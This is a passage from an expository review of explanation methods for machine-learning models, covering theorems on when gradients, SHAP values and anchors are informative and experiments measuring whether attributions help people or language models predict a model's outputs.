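The theory begins with $\mathcal{F}$, the set of all models that the user thinks possible. Suppose the user knows only that the model $f$ is a straight line, so $\mathcal{F}$ contains every straight line. They then learn that the output at $x_0 = 1$ is 3, which leaves the lines that pass through that point:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

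An explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ narrows the set further, to the models that also have the same explanation at $x_0$:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

If the explanation is a gradient of 2, the only line left is $2x + 1$.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be worthless. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A gradient of zero at $x_0$ rules out trees that split exactly there. But moving such a split slightly gives a tree that isn't ruled out and makes the same predictions on any new inputs we are likely to draw.

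Günther and colleagues therefore compare predictions instead of models. They draw $n$ new inputs at random, $S = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and consider every pattern of outputs that the models in each set could produce on them. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance of drawing inputs on which the second set allows fewer patterns than the first:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0.$$

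Here $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the set of patterns that models in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce on $S$. In the example with straight lines, the output at a new input of 2 could be anything before the user sees the gradient, but must be 5 afterwards. A method is informative for a class of models if its explanations pass this test for every model in the class and almost every input, once $n$ is large enough. The method is fully uninformative if its explanations never pass, however large $n$ is.

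The standard is low, because an explanation passes if it rules out a single pattern in a tiny neighbourhood. But an explanation that only repeats the model's output fails, even though it is always true, because it never rules anything out. A gradient also adds nothing if the user already knows it, for instance because all the models in $\mathcal{F}$ are linear with the same slopes.

### Why gradients fail on unrestricted functions

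If all the user knows is that the model is differentiable, gradients are fully uninformative. To prove this, take any model $g$ with the right output at $x_0$ but the wrong gradient, and any set of new inputs. With probability 1, none of the new inputs is exactly $x_0$, so there is a gap around $x_0$ that contains none of them. We can then repair the gradient inside the gap. With one feature, the repaired model is

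$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + \frac{1}{k}\sin\bigl(k\,[f'(x_0) - g'(x_0)]\,(x - x_0)\bigr)\,\varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 at $x_0$ and fades smoothly to zero before the edge of the gap. At $x_0$ the added term is zero, but its slope is exactly the missing $f'(x_0) - g'(x_0)$. At the new inputs, $\tilde g$ and $g$ are equal. So every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

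The added wiggle is never higher than $1/k$, and $k$ can be as large as we like, so the result holds even if the user knows that the model is within 0.001 of a straight line. A wiggle too low to matter can still have any slope. A line fitted to outputs over a wide range would reveal almost everything about such a model, so the failure comes more from the gradient describing only a tiny neighbourhood than from any complexity that matters in practice.

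Limiting a model's slope doesn't make local explanations informative, because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast within that limit. Restricting the model to ReLU networks doesn't help either if their size is unlimited, since they can contain the same kind of bump built from straight pieces.

### How far a gradient reaches when curvature is limited

Gradients become informative when the user also knows a limit $\beta$ on how quickly the slope can change:

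$$|f'(x) - f'(y)| \le \beta\,|x - y|.$$

If the slope at $x_0$ is $f'(x_0)$, then at a distance $t$ to the right it is at least $f'(x_0) - \beta t$. Adding up these slopes along the way gives a lower limit for the output:

$$f(x_0 + t) \;\ge\; f(x_0) + f'(x_0)\,t - \frac{\beta}{2}\,t^2.$$

Suppose a bank's model has one feature and approves applicants whose score is positive. An applicant has a score of 0.2, and the slope there is 0.3. The bank has revealed that the slope is always between −1 and 1, and that $\beta = 1$. If the feature rises by $t$, the score is at least $0.2 + 0.3t - 0.5t^2$, which is positive until $t = 1$. If it falls by $r$, the score is at least $0.2 - 0.3r - 0.5r^2$, which is positive until $r = 0.4$. The applicant can therefore be sure of approval anywhere between those two points.

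Without the gradient, the applicant could be sure of approval only within 0.2 on either side, because the score might already be changing at the maximum rate of 1. The benefit of the gradient shrinks as the limit on curvature loosens:

| Limit on curvature ($\beta$) | Approval is certain this far to the left | Approval is certain this far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
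| 100 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the worst case for the lower rows, the score quickly reverses direction and then falls at the maximum rate. The gradient is 0.3 in every row, so an applicant who sees only the gradient can't tell whether it is informative. Günther and colleagues conclude that anyone who receives an explanation also needs to know how complex the model is.

As an alternative, they suggest publishing the gradient with a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. This makes the gradient informative without any limit on curvature elsewhere. It also suits ReLU networks. Their slope jumps between linear regions, so they can't satisfy a limit on curvature everywhere, but the distance to the nearest boundary is a natural radius. For the network $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) and the boundary is about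 0.71 away. Someone who knows both facts can predict every output within that distance. The inequalities that OpenBox stores for each region would be enough to calculate such a radius for a small trained network, though the radius could be tiny.

### SHAP and the depth of trees

Günther and colleagues prove that the marginal version of SHAP is fully uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP uses outputs from all over the input space and so might seem harder to defeat with a small local change.

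The proof uses the fact that SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a new random input almost never shares an exact value with $x_0$. One can therefore change a deep tree's outputs at new inputs without changing the SHAP values at $x_0$, by adjusting its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same.

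For example, suppose two features are each uniform between 0 and 1, and a model outputs 0 everywhere. At (0.5, 0.5) both SHAP values are zero. We can build another model with the same output and SHAP values there, but with an output of 1 at three new inputs. We draw a square with an area of 0.001 around each of the three and set the output inside to 1, which raises the average by 0.003. Setting the output to −0.03 in another region with an area of 0.1 brings the average back to zero. As long as the squares and the region avoid the lines $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the SHAP values at (0.5, 0.5) stay the same.

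The same is true of models without interactions if each feature's part can be an arbitrarily deep tree. This is more surprising, because SHAP describes these models best. Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for some very simple models that are constant on each cell of a grid. If two features are always equal, all the data lie on a diagonal line, but the attributions depend on cells off the diagonal, where no real input falls.

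The proof doesn't work for tabular data whose features can take only a few values, such as yes or no. Two yes/no features allow only four possible inputs. SHAP gives the average output, so anyone who knows how common each input is and has seen three of the outputs can work out the fourth.

Limiting a tree's depth makes SHAP informative because a shallow tree has too few leaves to offset a change in its output near one input with changes elsewhere. For example, a tree might split once on a single feature that is uniform between 0 and 1. If it outputs 0 at 0.3 and the SHAP value there is −0.2, its average output is 0.2 by completeness. This tree cannot output 0 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5, because it would have to split between those inputs and output 1 everywhere above the split, which would make its average between 0.5 and 0.6. A deeper tree could output 1 near 0.5 and return to 0 soon afterwards,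 keeping the average at 0.2.

This positive result can be very weak. A tree of depth $K$ has up to $2^K$ leaves, and the proof needs enough new inputs to use up all of them. SHAP therefore counts as informative for trees of depth 30, but the proof only shows that it rules out some patterns on more than a billion inputs. The definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals, and Günther and colleagues call measuring this the natural next problem.

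### Any finite number of explanations

Defenders of attribution could accept these results for single explanations and still expect a large collection to add up to something. Günther and colleagues extend their definition to test this. For a set of explained inputs $T = \{z_1, \dots, z_m\}$, they compare the models that have the right outputs at all of them with those that also have the right explanations:

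$$\mathcal{F}^T_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(z) = f(z) \text{ and } \mathcal{E}(g, z) = \mathcal{E}(f, z) \text{ for all } z \in T\}.$$

They prove that if gradients or SHAP values are fully uninformative for one input, they remain so for any finite number of inputs. For gradients, the proof puts a separate gap around each explained input and a wiggle inside each gap. For SHAP, the points that share a value with any of the $m$ explained inputs still have zero total probability, so one set of tiny boxes and one compensating region are enough to preserve all the attributions.

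So if we know only that a model is differentiable, its gradients at a million points rule out no pattern of predictions that its outputs at the same points would have allowed. Statistics calculated from the explanations, such as average SHAP values, can't rule out any more than the explanations themselves. This result comes closest to proving the critics' claim that many local explanations together do not amount to an interpretation.

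The theorem is compatible with the fact that dependence plots can completely describe a model without interactions, because a complete description requires the attribution at every value of each feature. A real plot has a finite number of dots, and a deep tree's output could vary in any way between them. People who see a smooth curve in the dots are assuming that the model is also smooth between them. They may well be right, but the assumption comes from their knowledge of the model or the subject, and the theorem applies only to people without such knowledge.

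The theorem also sets a very strict standard of evidence, since a pattern has to become impossible and not just unlikely. Anchors, another kind of explanation, show how much this matters. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", along with the share of the inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the input under explanation. Suppose that share is 99 percent. If we draw ten new applicants who satisfy the rule, there is a 90 percent chance that all ten get the same decision, which most people would consider very useful to know. But for trees of unlimited depth the anchor is fully uninformative, because the exceptions could happen to include all ten. Only an anchor without exceptions passes the test. (The theorem about many explanations covers anchors only if they don't overlap, since two overlapping anchors with exceptions can sometimes be combined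 into one without any.)

Günther and colleagues want to extend the theory to conclusions that are highly probable rather than certain. People can already reach such conclusions about models of any complexity by testing their guesses. Suppose someone studies a thousand attributions, guesses a rule for the model's decisions, and finds that the rule is correct for all of a thousand new inputs. They can then be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of inputs like these. The evidence for the rule comes from the test, but the attributions may have helped them find it. Günther and colleagues likewise think uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

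When curvature is limited, outputs and gradients at enough points together describe the whole model approximately. With one feature between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, outputs and gradients at intervals of 0.1 determine every other output to within 0.00125, because every input is within 0.05 of a point where the tangent is known. But with ten features, a grid with the same spacing has $11^{10}$ points, or about 26 billion. The outputs and gradients at those points would still predict new outputs well, but nobody could read them all. Real data usually fill only a small part of such a grid, so fewer points would be needed, but how many fewer depends on the data.

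### Are trained networks simple enough?

These theorems describe the worst case among possible models, and training might produce much simpler networks. Useful limits on curvature are hard to prove for large networks, so most of the evidence about how simple they are is indirect.

Günther and colleagues point out that the gradients of ordinary image networks often look like noise, while those of networks trained to resist small changes designed to fool them often make sense to people. They see this as fitting their theorem, and it is plausible that a network whose output barely reacts to small changes has fewer sharp bumps near its training images. But the connection is loose. A limit on the slope isn't enough for the theorem, which also requires the slope to change slowly. A gradient can also look sensible to people without helping them predict anything. The theorems cover only tabular data,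 and the paper leaves images, text and language models to future work.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares linear approximations of the same language model layer at different inputs. Because a layer has many outputs, it has a Jacobian instead of a gradient, which is a table of the slopes of every output with respect to every input. The researchers wanted to know whether they could calculate Jacobians once and reuse them to steer a model on new prompts. They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and found the directions in which the layer's output responds most strongly. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how well these directions matched.

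For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the middle-layer scores were around 0.5. Three other models showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested a mix of computer code, Japanese text and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The Jacobians matched better within each kind of prompt than between kinds, but still shared some directions across kinds.

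This is evidence that at least some local linear approximations of a language model are related to each other, but it falls well short of establishing a limit on curvature. The measurements cover only single layers and the last token of the prompt, so they don't show how the whole model responds when an earlier word changes. The score also compares only the directions in which the outputs move, and doesn't depend on which changes to the input move them. A tent map that folds an interval twenty times would get a perfect score of 1 for every pair of inputs, because its slope changes only in sign and the score is unaffected by sign. Yet its gradient at one input is almost useless for predicting the output at another. The example is somewhat unfair to the score, because a match is trivial when there is only one direction to compare, and much less so in a language model, which has thousands.

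Golden's linear maps are another reason for caution, because they fail a short distance from their input. The two results are compatible because Golden's maps cover the whole network, and moderate differences in each layer can build up over dozens of layers.

Other researchers are already combining many Jacobians into one. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the "Jacobian lens", a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced the same year. It averages the Jacobians from an intermediate layer to the final one over many prompts and token positions, then uses the result to find a direction for each word that makes the model more disposed to produce it. In the notation of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the average is

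$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,p}\Bigl[\,\sum_{p' \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Bigr],$$

where $h_{\ell,p}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, $L$ is the final layer, and $x$ is the prompt.

The Jacobian lens averages a huge collection of local linear maps into a single matrix, which is the kind of summary that critics say such a collection lacks. But an average keeps only what the maps have in common. For the tent map, the average slope is zero, because the graph goes up as much as it goes down. If the lens works well for a language model, it is because the model's Jacobians have enough in common not to cancel out. Even then, the average doesn't show how much the response to a particular prompt differs from the typical one.

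### Do explanations work only where nobody needs them?

If explanations are informative only for simple models, they may be useless for the models people most want to understand. Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Günther's co-authors, made this argument in a talk that Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog in December 2023. Hullman compares it to earlier research on clustering, or sorting data into groups. Researchers could prove that clustering algorithms worked, but only under assumptions so strong that anyone could see the groups in the data. Similarly, SHAP provably recovers models without interactions, but people can already read those models. Adding interaction terms helps only until the explanations become as hard to read as the models.

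The objection is persuasive for SHAP, but a model can be regular enough for local explanations to be informative without being simple enough to need no explanation. A model with a thousand features might have no short description and still curve very gently. Nobody could understand it from its formula, but a gradient with a stated limit on curvature would let a user predict its outputs near any input. Similarly, a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, too many for most people to take in.

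Whether anyone needs an explanation also depends on who is asking. A bank's analysts can read a linear model directly, but a rejected applicant can't see it. An applicant who knows that the model is linear can use a gradient to work out how any change in their inputs would change the score. The bank would have to disclose what kind of model it uses, which is less than disclosing the model itself.

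A few types of explanation are informative even for arbitrarily complex models. Günther and colleagues prove this for the nearest counterfactual, which is the closest altered input that gets a different decision. If the nearest rejected applicant is at a distance of 0.4 from an approved one, everyone closer than that must also be approved. Likewise, an anchor without exceptions is informative because it guarantees the decision throughout a region.

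However, programs usually use shortcuts that find a nearby counterfactual but can't prove that it is the nearest. Unless the user knows something else about the model, such a counterfactual reveals only the decision for one more input. For instance, if the model gives the counterfactual a score of −0.3 and the model's slope never exceeds 1, it must also reject everyone within 0.3 of the counterfactual. Without such a limit on the slope, the explanation is informative only if someone checks an entire region of inputs, which generally gets harder as networks grow.

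## Whether attributions help people predict a model

The theorems about informative explanations describe what a perfect reasoner could rule out with certainty. Real users guess, learn from examples and draw on what they know about the subject, so an explanation might help them even if it rules nothing out, or confuse them even if it rules out a lot. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by asking people to predict a model's outputs with and without them. Attributions clearly helped in a few experiments, mostly when the features were meaningful by themselves or the model relied on something easy to see. In many others, they made no measurable difference.

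### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two kinds of test in 2017. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person knows the output for one input and predicts what it would be if that input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might try to predict whether the model would have approved the loan if they had paid off a debt.

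A high score on either test isn't enough to show that explanations work, because people can often predict an accurate model by doing its task themselves. Suppose a model classifies 81 percent of film reviews correctly. Someone who reads each review and always gives the right answer will match the model 81 percent of the time without knowing anything about it. Researchers therefore need to measure how well people do without explanations, and count only the improvement:

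$$\text{help} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}.$$

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, added two precautions. They chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so someone who always gives the right answer scores only 50 percent. They also explained one set of inputs and tested people on another, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. For example, LIME's display includes a predicted probability, and anyone who knows the average output can add the values in a complete attribution to it to get the model's output.

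### Small effects on tables and text

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions of the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a network's decisions and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of the network's decision on the original input.

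On the census data, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by 11.3 percentage points from an average of 70.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, with an interval from about −9 to 11. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit on text, so it doesn't rule one out.

The researchers also tested anchors, examples of similar cases, paths to an input with a different output, and a combination of all the methods. Of these, only similar cases had a clear effect, improving counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. Only two of the 20 overlapping comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and about one would be expected by chance. LIME's success on the census data is therefore encouraging but far from conclusive.

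One test item shows how LIME can mislead a careful reader. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it classified as negative. LIME's five chosen words included all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant term of 0.91. Anyone who did the sum would expect the review to stay positive. LIME estimates the effect of removing words, but this item replaced them with other words. Only 7 of 13 participants got the item right after seeing an explanation, and no method improved on their earlier answers.

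In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a better chance to learn about a model by letting them experiment with it. Their 173 participants, recruited online, worked with models that classify hotel reviews as fake or genuine. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task, so they can't predict a model well by solving it themselves. The main model, a widely used language model called BERT, was right 89.8 percent of the time.

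Participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then edited the review to make the model less confident, without changing its account of the stay, and watched the model's confidence change as they typed. In the 20 training rounds, most groups also saw highlights on the words an explanation method scored as important. The 10 test rounds had no highlights. The table shows the results for BERT, in percent.

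| Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Outputs reversed by editing, in training | Outputs reversed by editing, in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Weights of a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same weights, plus lists of its strongest words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

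None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated Gradients helped people reverse outputs only while the highlights were visible. In the test rounds, only the last method in the table clearly helped, raising the share of reversed outputs by 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). It used a linear model trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 extra reviews, and showed participants the 20 words that this model associated most strongly with each class.

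This result casts some doubt on the claim that linear summaries can't help people understand a network. The linear imitation agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of the extra reviews, so on this task BERT behaved much like a weighted count of words. Each LIME explanation covered the words of only one review, and participants had to combine 20 of them in their heads, while a program had combined thousands of reviews to produce the lists. That difference probably explains LIME's failure here better than its linearity does.

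But the people with the lists were no better than the others at guessing BERT's output. They knew which words would push it towards "fake", but apparently not how the effects of all the words in a review would add up. Adding them up unaided is difficult even when the weights are known. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

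### Knowing when an explanation applies

LIME's explanations also don't show which inputs they hold for. In a film review that contains "not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader might then expect "not" to be positive in "not good" as well. LIME's inventors considered this a serious weakness and proposed rules as a remedy in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). The rule, or anchor, for this review is that "not" and "bad" both appear, so a reader can see that it doesn't apply to "not good".

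A study of 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine-learning course compared anchors with LIME. The students predicted the outputs of a model of people's incomes, a model of whether released prisoners would be arrested again, and a model that answers questions about photographs. They were told to answer only when they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, they got between 93 and 100 percent of their answers right, depending on the task, compared with 58 to 98 percent after one LIME explanation. They also answered faster with anchors, averaging 13 seconds per prediction on the income data, compared with 28.5 seconds with LIME.

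These percentages leave out the cases that students declined to answer, and students declined many more cases with anchors. Multiplying the accuracy by the share of cases answered gives a rough estimate of the share of all test cases that students got right. Subtracting that from the share answered gives the share they got wrong.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
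| Income | 44% right, 36% wrong | 61% right, 28% wrong | 43% right, 0% wrong |
| Re-arrest | 53% right, 11% wrong | 54% right, 1% wrong | 24% right, 1% wrong |
| First photograph | 24% right, 15% wrong | 41% right, 30% wrong | 30% right, 2% wrong |
| Second photograph | 21% right, 10% wrong | 41% right, 13% wrong | 27% right, 0% wrong |

Students got more cases right with LIME than with anchors on all four tasks, but they also got far more wrong on three of them. From anchors, they mainly learned when not to answer. This is valuable if mistakes are serious, but less useful to someone who needs a prediction in every case. When Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question, anchors improved accuracy by 5.0 points on tables and 1.7 points on text, but neither gain was statistically significant.

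The estimates also come from few students and vary a lot. With a second LIME explanation, accuracy rose from 68 to 90 percent for incomes but fell from 98 to 73 percent for re-arrests. Students always predicted without explanations first, so practice could account for part of the improvement with either method.

### When it helps to know where to look

An experiment with images found the clearest benefits of attributions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six methods on 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw only one method, or none, so practice can't explain the differences between groups. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs and, in most groups, a map of the important pixels. They then predicted the network's outputs on seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice with other images.

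In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. People without attribution maps predicted its outputs correctly 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 82 percent for those given maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions of an image. SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers parts of the image, also produced statistically significant improvements.

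In the second task, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. People's accuracy at predicting the network rose from 75 percent without maps to about 85 percent with the gradient or SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients helped almost as much. In the third, the network distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, often confusing them. People's average accuracy at predicting it was 60 percent without maps and no higher with any of the six methods.

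Another group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas of the images and did not depend on the network. These maps didn't significantly improve predictions on any task, so the benefits in the first two tasks didn't come only from people paying more attention to the images.

Colin and colleagues suggest that attributions show people which part of an image matters to a network, but not what about that part matters. A map that highlights the snow behind a wolf makes the network's rule obvious, but one that highlights a fox's ears doesn't reveal whether the network responds to their length, width or colour. The researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this idea, but with only three tasks it remains a plausible hypothesis. The maps' scores on a standard measure of faithfulness didn't explain the differences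 in usefulness. Some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had the best scores.

However, people seem to need a reasonably accurate attribution map. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI system that classified artificial time series. The researchers had written the system's rule themselves, so they could control how much of the highlighted region overlapped with the part the rule used. People predicted the system less accurately when the overlap was 70 or 55 percent than when it was 100 percent. Their accuracy did not drop further between 70 and 55 percent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive.

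Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Others predicted the system accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. All the groups saw highlights, so the experiment measures how much correct highlights help compared with incorrect ones, not compared with none.

### How people read the bars

For tabular data, software usually displays an attribution as one bar for each feature, pointing towards one output or the other. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use these bars by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted the outputs of wine-quality models with five features. Everyone who saw signed bars came to add them up and choose the side with the larger total, though some looked only at the longest bars or counted how many pointed each way.

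With SHAP this strategy usually works because of completeness, but it means reading the model's output from the explanation. A person could do it without looking at the wine's features, and would learn nothing about how a higher alcohol content affects the output. When the researchers removed the bars, participants tried to remember the bars for similar wines. Participants who saw only the sizes of the bars, not their directions, sometimes learned rules that ignored the features' values, such as choosing type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol. These rules fail because a feature's importance depends on its value.

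A larger experiment by the same researchers suggests that the best kind of explanation depends on the model. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people made 27,600 predictions about networks that classified wines and mushrooms. They saw the weights of a linear model, a decision tree, or both, which approximated the network as a whole rather than single outputs. Weights helped most with wine, where the relationships were close to linear, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where they were not. Participants also did worse at changing a feature to get a different output than at predicting the output, probably because they had to reason backwards from the result.

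This fits the mathematical results on when linear explanations are informative. It also suggests that the results for the census data and the film reviews in Hase and Bansal's study could both be right. A column such as education means something similar for every person in a table, so what people learn from one explanation may carry over to the next, but a word's effect depends much more on the words around it.

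### A language model in place of the person

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this to compare attributions with explanations that language models write themselves. They had three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) answer two questions about a Wikipedia passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions in all. They then gave GPT-5-mini the first question and a model's answer to it, and had it predict the same model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

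Hong and Roth call this counterfactual simulation, although the second question is a different one about the same passage rather than a small edit of the first.

The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of a passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. Hong and Roth combined it with L-SHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values that uses only combinations of neighbouring parts. The program first scored whole sentences, then the words in the highest-scoring sentence. A template turned the result into a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence or word.

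The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top sentence and word, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
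| Model's own justification, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words did not help people predict the model's answers. In the researchers' example, a model correctly answered that Arthur Woolf patented a certain steam engine in 1805, and the top-ranked word was "Arthur". Knowing this barely helps a reader predict how the model will answer another question.

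Sentences helped much more, and Hong and Roth checked whether any sentence would have done as well. For Llama, a random sentence from the passage improved exact matches by 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence. They rightly conclude that the attribution carries information that a random sentence lacks, but that information could be about the passage rather than the model.

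One reason to suspect this is that GPT-5-mini may not have seen the passage. In Hong and Roth's general description, the predictor sees the whole input, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and any explanation. If the prompts are complete, a quoted sentence could help just because it contains the second answer. In the steam-engine example, the top sentence also mentions that Woolf invented a related method in 1804. A predictor could answer a question about that date from the sentence, but not from the rewritten version, which leaves the date out. Such omissions may be why the rewritten explanations helped so little.

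A random sentence controls for the benefit of seeing any text from the passage, but not for the benefit of seeing relevant text. The sentence that answers one question is probably more likely than a random one to be relevant to another question about the same topic. A better comparison would be a relevant sentence chosen without access to the model, for example by a search program.

Hong and Roth ran this kind of comparison for step-by-step reasoning. They gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. For Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points, Qwen's added 22.8 and Mistral's added 19.0. Across all combinations, another model's reasoning provided between 79 and 98 percent of the benefit of the model's own. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the task rather than about the particular model. The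 same could well be true of the top sentences.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in its training data. The smaller model could read the passage directly. Training on top sentences, top words or both changed its exact matches by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while training on step-by-step reasoning improved them by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Attributions may just be hard to learn from in this way, but this result would be expected if they had helped GPT-5-mini mainly by supplying text.

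The size of the benefit also depends on which model makes the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, Llama's top sentences added only 3.9 points, while its step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

### Can a language model stand in for a person?

A more general problem with using language models as substitutes for people is that they are often good at the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. Half the test inputs were ones the classifier got wrong. The language models still predicted more than 70 percent of the outputs on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without examples or explanations.

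A predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50 percent on this test. To reach 70 percent, it must also match at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The language models had no information about this classifier, so they must have made many of the same mistakes independently. They could therefore appear to understand the classifier when they were only solving the task in a similar way.

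Explanations, including LIME attributions, only slightly improved three language models' predictions of the classifier's outputs, and they made the predictions of a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, worse. For one set of occupations, two explanations led to the same average score, although one gave dental qualifications as evidence that someone was a dentist and the other gave words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against it. Explanations helped most with a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models couldn't rely as much on their own judgment. Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

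Researchers have tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues show that this creates another problem. They wrote an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real explanation of its type. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing with more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several language models.

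Similar doubts apply when researchers train a network to make the predictions. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, found that a network trained to imitate another did so best when its input included pairs of related phrases, rather than scores for single words from Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. This would be expected if interactions matter. But the network also received the explanations during the test, and it could have learned to find clues to the output in them that no person would notice.

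Language models may still be a cheap way to rule out bad explanations, since an explanation that helps neither a person nor a capable language model probably isn't very useful. But a benefit to GPT-5-mini isn't evidence of a benefit to people, and Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely the two correspond. Their earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), included human participants, but it concerned explanations that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers, not attributions.

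### Liking an explanation

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them, although asking them is much easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its decision. On film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating (4.8), although it improved participants' accuracy in predicting the model by only one percentage point. A one-point increase in the rating of a text explanation was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so any relationship is probably weak. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings matched their accuracy only when the highlights were completely correct. Since users normally can't check whether an attribution is correct, they can't tell when to trust their feeling that they understood it.

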